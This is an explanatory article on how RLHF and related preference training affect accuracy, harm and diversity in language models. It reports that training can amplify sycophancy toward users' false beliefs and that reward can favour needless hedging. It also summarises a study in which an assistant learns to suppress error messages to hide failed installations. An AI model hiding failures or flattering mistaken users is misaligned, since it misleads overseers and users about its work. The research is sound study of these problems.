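# How preference-based fine-tuning of language models shapes information quality

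## How human preference judgements are used to train a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as models of this kind. Their developers then train them further, partly on judgements from people who read two or more answers to the same question and mark the best one. This is called preference-based fine-tuning, and the people who compare the answers are called annotators. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a second program that predicts the annotators' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that this program scores highly.

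*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern form of the technique, known as RLHF, to a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI named RLHF as the training method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. The technique is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or state a rule for one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts this as an advantage but also describes a related weakness, which is that the training rewards approval, and a model can earn approval by being right or by sounding confident when it is wrong. How often approval and correctness diverge, and for which qualities of an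 answer, is an empirical question and depends on how the training works.

### From base model to chatbot

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, into a family of models named InstructGPT. The models came in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

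GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model holds a great deal of information, but it continues the user's text instead of replying to it. Lambert shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

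Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a language model to respond to prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers token by token. This method is limited because each example shows the model one acceptable answer, but not which other answers would be better or worse.

To collect comparisons, the team gathered about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website, and had the models write between four and nine answers to each. A contractor ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases.

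A few tens of thousands of rankings cannot cover everything a chatbot might write, so the next step generalises from them. A reward model is a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number, a prediction of how much annotators would like a given answer. To turn numbers into choices, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

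$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With equal rewards, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 0.85, the answer with the higher reward wins about 70% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 it wins about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B, the loss is 0.36 when the annotator chose A and 1.21 when the annotator chose B, and the higher loss leads to a larger correction to the model.

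The reward predicts annotators' approval, so it reflects truth or harm only to the extent that annotators noticed and cared about them. The formula also places every answer on one scale and treats disagreement as noise. A 70% win rate for answer A over answer B therefore has the same effect whether each annotator would choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B.

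Finally comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody reads these answers. To stop the model from wandering into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

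$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model at the start, usually the SFT model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes the logarithm of how much likelier the new model makes an answer than the old one did, and averages it over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree. The symbol $\beta$ stands for optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less drift costs and the harder training pushes towards high reward. (Most technical papers use the letter the other way up, for the weight on the penalty, so their large $\beta$ is a weak push.)

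Ouyang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.02, which makes $\beta$ equal to 50. Annotators rated the answers worse when the penalty was removed or its weight was raised to 2. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. Fine-tuning therefore produced most of the difference a user would notice with less than 2% of the computing used for the original training.

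### Doing without the reinforcement learning

RLHF requires several models in memory at once and is awkward to run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the shared term, which is very expensive to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of preferred answers $y_w$ and rejected answers $y_l$:

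$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. It took some months to catch on. By Lambert's account, the breakthrough came in late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps.

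Best-of-$n$ selection is simpler still and changes no parameters. The model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the selected answer beats a single ordinary draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the same reward model. The intuition is that each of $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is therefore at most 80% for four draws and about 94% for sixteen. The drift from the starting model, in the same KL units as before, is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For sixteen draws, this bound is about 1.8. Developers also use the method to make training data, as Meta did when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on the winning answers.

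### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, preference training made up nearly all of fine-tuning, but it is now one of several stages. Lambert's textbook, which runs to November 2026, lists it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer, replaces preference judgements. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied more on verifiable rewards for its reasoning model R1. It began with a long run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and added reward models for general preferences in the final stage. More recent reports, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, describe training a set of specialist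 models and then merging their skills into one.

The share of the remaining preference judgements that comes from people cannot be reliably estimated, because the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Lambert describes a shift from human to synthetic data, including comparisons made by AI judges, but still treats collecting human comparisons as a standard part of the work. It is fairly clear, though, that human or AI preference judgements remain the usual signal for qualities that automatic tests cannot settle. A unit test can show whether code runs, but not whether an answer to a worried patient is tactful, suitably cautious or one-sided.

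### Harm, accuracy and diversity, and how researchers measure them

Harmfulness covers text that abuses or threatens people, encourages violence or self-harm, or gives dangerous advice. It is hard to measure because harm depends on how the text is used. Ouyang and colleagues at first had annotators mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guessing about what a customer would do with the text. They switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains sexual or violent content or denigrates a protected class. Researchers also use automatic tests. RealToxicityPrompts supplies sentence openings, some of them toxic, and a classifier called Perspective scores the model's continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Other tests count how many dangerous requests a model fulfils. A full account also includes the opposite error, over-refusal,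 measured as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones.

Accuracy means that the model's statements are true. Ouyang and colleagues avoided the word "honesty" for their measurements because honesty compares a statement with a belief, and nobody can tell what a model believes. They used two tests. The first counts invented facts in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied. The second, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model could avoid false answers by always replying "I have no comment", so TruthfulQA also reports the share of answers that are both true and informative.

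Calibration is also part of accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points.

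Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers. To measure diversity of wording, they count how many of the short word sequences are distinct. To measure diversity of meaning, they either convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together, and measure the distances, or group answers that mean the same thing and count the groups. To measure diversity of viewpoint, they compare the spread of the model's answers with an outside standard, often an opinion survey. These measures can disagree, since twenty answers may have few phrases in common and still give the same advice.

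### What InstructGPT's annotators were like, and what the training changed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them based on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the topics and cultural groups for which they said they could recognise sensitive speech. The cut-offs were soft, at about 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in this process, because people who share the researchers' judgement are more likely to be hired.

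Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI also recruited a second group, which it did not screen and whose judgements it did not use for training. Members of this group agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77%, and liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the particular preferences of the 40 contractors, although both groups came from the same two suppliers.

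The researchers instructed annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They acknowledged the mismatch and attributed it to the difficulty of deciding when a model should refuse.

Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks with a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results of automatic tests, given here for the largest models, are more mixed.

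| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Gender bias (Winogender), no instruction; 1 = no bias | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2), F1 score | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |

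The large gain on TruthfulQA seems to come from the preference stage, because SFT alone barely changed the score. But the smallest InstructGPT gave true answers slightly less often than the smallest GPT-3. The toxicity result is weaker than usually described. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage vanished, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training seems to have taught the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Even the improvement under the respectful prompt is hard to credit to the annotators' comparisons, because the SFT model had already reached nearly the same score.

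InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The test used pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she" and measured how evenly the model split its probability between them. InstructGPT matched GPT-3 by default and did worse when told to be respectful (0.696 against 0.796). The researchers suspected that such instructions make the model favour one sentence more strongly, whether or not it is a stereotype.

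Plain PPO cut the reading comprehension score to 43.7, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into training recovered most of the loss. Making the drift penalty a hundred times stronger did not fix the problem in tests on the smallest model.

InstructGPT's developers describe a failure in which the model was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The developers had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they thought it likely that the reward model had learned from the annotators' judgements to score hedged answers higher.

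These results shaped early expectations of RLHF. Citing chiefly InstructGPT, Liu (2023) argued in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that RLHF had significant potential to reduce harmful output and improve information integrity, meaning how dependable and trustworthy information is. Liu also expected RLHF to reduce bias if developers used a diverse range of annotators, but worried that a model that follows instructions well could help people write disinformation. Later studies test Liu's central expectation. The InstructGPT evidence for it is good on truthfulness in the larger models, but the evidence on toxicity holds only under certain conditions. InstructGPT provides almost no evidence about the diversity of answers, because OpenAI's criteria were that a model be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model can meet all three while giving everyone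 the same answer.

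## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to the RLHF objective as a step towards DPO. The same solution also predicts which kinds of answer become more common during training, and by how much. Much of the theory about the side effects of preference-based fine-tuning starts from it.

### How training reweights answers

Consider a single prompt, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$. (This is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the training objective given earlier.) The ideal trained model is

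$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(y)}$ over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. To see why this model is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}+\log Z\right]$. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any candidate model $\pi$,

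$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate model. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi=\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ scores higher than any other model.

If one answer earns a reward $\Delta$ higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Answers with equal rewards keep the same odds against each other, and an answer the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training.

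Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and wrongly says it probably does. If 30% of the starting model's answers endorse this belief, and their reward is one point higher than that of answers correcting it, the share of endorsing answers rises to 54% at $\beta=1$ and 90% at $\beta=3$. $\beta$ and the reward gap affect this share only through their product, so a three-point gap at $\beta=1$ has the same effect as a one-point gap at $\beta=3$. Values of $\beta$ from different studies are therefore comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale.

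The formula also applies to answers that training makes less common. If 5% of the starting answers are harmful and these score three points lower than the rest, training at $\beta=1$ cuts their share to about 0.3%. Stronger training reduces the share further, but never to zero.

Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $nU^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a small but consistent advantage has the same effect as a large one. If every endorsing answer in the muscle example scores above every correction, a correction is selected only when all $n$ draws are corrections. The share of endorsing answers is then 76% with four draws and 99.7% with sixteen.

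### Why agreement with a mistaken user can grow

Shapira and colleagues use the reweighting formula to explain sycophancy, which they define narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. Their first theorem gives the change in the share of endorsing answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

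The covariance is positive when endorsing answers have a higher average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than the starting model's other answers. Nothing in the proof is specific to sycophancy, and $g$ could equally measure rudeness or length. For a yes-or-no trait with starting share $p$, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with the trait and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. In the muscle example at $\beta=1$, this is $0.3\times0.7\times(2.72-1)/1.52$, or 0.24, which takes the share from 30% to 54%.

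The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that confidently knows the facts is largely safe from this drift. Their conclusion holds under weak pressure. If the share starts at 1%, the same one-point gap raises it to only about 3% at $\beta=1$, but to 17% at $\beta=3$.

Under weak pressure, the model drifts towards the group of answers with the higher average reward, but strong pressure can reverse the drift because the few highest-scoring answers come to dominate. Suppose all endorsing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 4. Endorsement has the higher average, and at $\beta=1$ its share rises from 30% to 43%. At $\beta=2$ its share falls to 9%, because the rare excellent corrections now make up most of the answers. Comparing average rewards can therefore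 give the wrong prediction for a heavily trained model.

### Tracing the drift to annotators

Optimisation amplifies a tilt in the reward but does not create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for its source in the annotators' comparisons. They focus on mixed pairs, in which one answer, $y_1$, endorses the false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that annotators choose the endorsing answer, and then average over the answers the starting model would give:

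$$B=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\!\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right]$$

If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the mixed-pair bias statistic $B$ equals the gap in average reward between endorsing and correcting answers. Under weak optimization pressure, a positive $B$ for a prompt means that sycophancy on that prompt will grow.

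$B$ can be negative even when annotators prefer endorsing answers in most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to near-certain defeats. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose the endorsing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60$, or about $-0.09$, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy.

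Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however large the majority, but it requires implausible numbers when the majority is large. If annotators chose endorsement 70% of the time, the bad endorsing answers in an example like this would have to win fewer than one comparison in 2,000. The share of comparisons that endorsement wins is therefore a reasonable guide only when it is well above half.

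Real preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They also prove that if all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the fitted model's probabilities differ from the true ones by $\varepsilon$ on average, the reward gap is at least $B-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of three percentage points, a $B$ above 0.33 guarantees that the fitted reward favours endorsement. A $B$ of 0.33 corresponds to annotators choosing the endorsing answer about 58% of the time on every mixed pair.

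The bias has no fixed political or factual direction. $B$ can be positive both for prompts that assert a claim and for prompts that deny it, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side of an issue can still train a reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may have this bias because they favour answers that feel supportive to the user, or because they share the user's misconception and favour answers that match their own beliefs. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. This prediction is a conjecture. The theorems also do not establish whether real annotators have the bias, which requires studies that measure their preferences directly.

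### A penalty for agreement, and a test of the theory

If the reward favours endorsement, the simplest correction is to subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty $\lambda$ on endorsing answers that prevents their share from growing:

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is one point, which equals the advantage that endorsing answers had, so their share stays at 30%. Of all the models that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the reward. But the penalty does not reduce the original 30%, and it depends on a detector that recognises both the user's false belief and the model's endorsement of it. Training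 against a detector can exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ selection by subtracting a similar signal.

They did test whether real reward models have the tilt and whether it predicts drift. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the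 model's first answer, and the three reward models gave similar results despite their difference in size.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-$n$ selection to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The share of sycophantic answers rose with $n$ on prompts where the reward favoured support and fell on the others. This matches the theory, although the test is fairly weak because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The result does show that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers another model generates without such instructions.

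The 30–40% figure needs some caution because the two instructions probably changed tone as well as content. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the tilt may be a preference for encouraging language. At least one question, about the model's favourite colour, has no factual answer. The figure also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, yet a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic overall after PPO than before it. The theory allows for this because shares move further on some prompts than on others, but comparing one pair of models is not enough to establish that this is the reason.

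### One reward for a divided public

The same formula predicts what happens when annotators disagree with one another. If 60% prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.41\beta}$, which is $1.5^\beta$. In general, if a share $p$ of annotators prefers A,

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi_\beta(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

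The next table gives the share of A among the trained model's answers when the starting model gives A and B equally often.

| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% to 40% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% to 20% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At $\beta=1$, the trained model reproduces the split in preferences. A higher $\beta$ puts more pressure on the model and exaggerates the majority's share. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically use settings equivalent to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. InstructGPT's setting was equivalent to a $\beta$ of 50.

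Training amplifies small stylistic preferences in the same way. If annotators are indifferent between two synonyms, training doesn't change how often the model uses each, but a 55/45 preference becomes 88/12 at $\beta=10$. Typicality bias, the tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, could produce many preferences of this size. Slocum and colleagues also expect calibration to suffer, because a model that puts 98% of its probability on the option that 60% of annotators favoured will be overconfident unless that option is almost always right.

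Magnifying the majority view can improve accuracy. If 70% of annotators recognise the correct answer to a factual question and the others are mistaken, training at $\beta=5$ yields the correct answer about 99% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the HH-RLHF preference dataset they used, and much of that may be random error, in which case some sharpening reduces the effect of the errors. But the Bradley–Terry formula treats all disagreement as noise, so the same sharpening can also erase legitimate minority views on other questions.

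A second distortion comes from the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with a perfect reward model and $\beta=1$, the trained model matches annotators' preferences only if the starting model gave both answers equal probability. With the same 60/40 split, a starting model that gives A 90% of the time ends up giving it 93% of the time, and one that gives A 10% of the time ends up giving it only 14% of the time, although most annotators prefer it. If the starting model gives one answer almost no probability, that answer virtually disappears whatever annotators think of it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

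They argue that such extremes are common. For pairs of answers generated by Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference was much more even. They suspect that this is because the answers differ in length, since every additional token lowers a text's probability. This makes lopsided pairs weaker evidence that opinions are lost. A model can express one opinion in millions of ways, each with a tiny probability, and diversity of viewpoint depends on their total.

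Both teams propose to change the penalty. The KL divergence keeps answers close to what the starting model would plausibly write and also keeps them spread out. Slocum and colleagues weight these two effects separately, so developers can increase the spread without weakening the constraint to stay close to the starting model. In principle, this can exactly reproduce the split among annotators, but in their experiments the best results came from a setting between the one that does so and ordinary training.

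Xiao and colleagues first replaced the objective's tie to the starting model with a reward for spreading probability across responses. OPT-1.3B then produced gibberish, because the reward model had never learned to give meaningless strings low scores. They next restored the tie only for text to which the starting model assigned low probability. This version brought the language model 29–41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, by a measure based on KL divergence. The measure compares the language model with the reward model, so it does not assess how well the reward model represents people.

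In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) identify a problem one step earlier, in the reward model. When several groups supply comparisons, the fitted reward reflects the average of their preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group contributes. The paper proves that this reward differs from a group's own reward by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

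In a test on film reviews by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive text and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short text and did not care about tone. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but the model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored brevity. Averaging the two groups' preferences does not fully explain this, because the average would still weakly favour short reviews, so some other feature of the training probably contributed. Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting annotators into groups by their choices, fitting a reward model to each group, and training the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

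A less demanding standard is that training should satisfy users well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that training can fail even at that, because comparisons convey little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.7 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, at 0.70 against 0.42. But if users fairly consistently choose the answer they value more, A wins about 53% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. The paper describes the single reward model as representing a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

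They measure the damage as the ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and what training delivers in the worst case. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $s/2$, where $s$ measures how sharply users' choices respond to differences in value. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a model no other model would beat in head-to-head comparisons, reaches this limit. For RLHF and DPO, the ratio can grow exponentially with $s$ when training must also keep the model close to the starting model. Nash learning would still choose A in the example above, so it offers a better worst-case guarantee but does not eliminate the damage.

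### When annotators see only part of what matters

All these results assume that annotators judge the answer itself, but annotators often cannot see everything that makes an answer good or bad. ChatGPT users, for instance, can rate a reply that draws on web pages they have not read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the annotator had seen everything, so it trains the model to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the annotator.

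In one of the paper's examples, a software assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on graphics chips. A successful installation earns 10 points, a visible failure loses 5, and skipping the installation earns 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses an extra $r$ points because the user dislikes being misled. The annotator sees only the log, where a successful installation looks the same with or without suppression, and a hidden failure looks the same as a skipped installation.

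Let $q$ be the probability that an annotator who sees no message about CUDA assigns to a hidden failure. To the annotator, the silent log then seems to be worth $-q(5+r)$ points, compared with $-5$ for a visible failure. Suppressing the message therefore scores better than showing the failure whenever $q<5/(5+r)$. If $r$ is 5, $q$ would have to exceed 1/2 to discourage the assistant from hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which is behaviour that scores better by leading annotators to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

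More suspicious annotators cause a different problem. The assistant should skip installing CUDA if the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of success. But a suspicious annotator may read the silent log as a hidden failure and mark it down, so training favours an attempt that leaves errors visible and will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, accepting a worse outcome to look less bad. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

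Their main theorem states that if the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, then it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. The result also extends to DPO. In small simulations of the CUDA example, the trained behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

A developer who knew what annotators could see, and what they would infer from it, could partly correct for their limited view. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong, a version with this knowledge found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. Some of the missing information cannot be recovered. A successful installation produces the same log with or without suppression, so no number of comparisons can show which the annotator would prefer. The nearest equivalent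 in ordinary chatbot training is a claim that annotators have no time to check. If they tend to believe such claims, a convincing fabrication receives nearly the same reward as the truth.

### What the results assume

The reweighting formula describes the result of perfect training. The analyses of sycophancy and majority amplification also assume a reward fitted to unlimited comparisons, and they treat each prompt separately. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference learned on one topic can spread to others.

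Real training also stops before it reaches the end point. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion, although the target itself remains biased, and that OpenAI appears to have stopped early. A prediction such as 99.9999% for the majority's answer is therefore best read as the direction in which training moves a model, and experiments are needed to measure how far it moves.

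Real models can also end up less varied than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. Because all valid answers earn the same reward, the ideal model keeps them in their original proportions. But a neural network may be unable to represent that ideal distribution, and strong enough pressure towards reward then favours whichever achievable model gives valid answers most often, even if it gives only a few different ones. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

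Newer theories are meant to describe training while it is under way. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers report that the framework held up in tests on several training pipelines.

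## What annotators prefer when they compare answers

Training amplifies any bias in annotators' comparisons, but the theory doesn't predict which way real annotators are biased. Researchers can look for bias by auditing comparisons that people have already made. They describe each answer by traits such as its confidence or its agreement with the user, then work out which traits are more common in the preferred answers. Other researchers produce answers that differ in a chosen trait and ask people to judge them. Neither approach requires training a language model on the judgements.

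### Answers that match the user's beliefs

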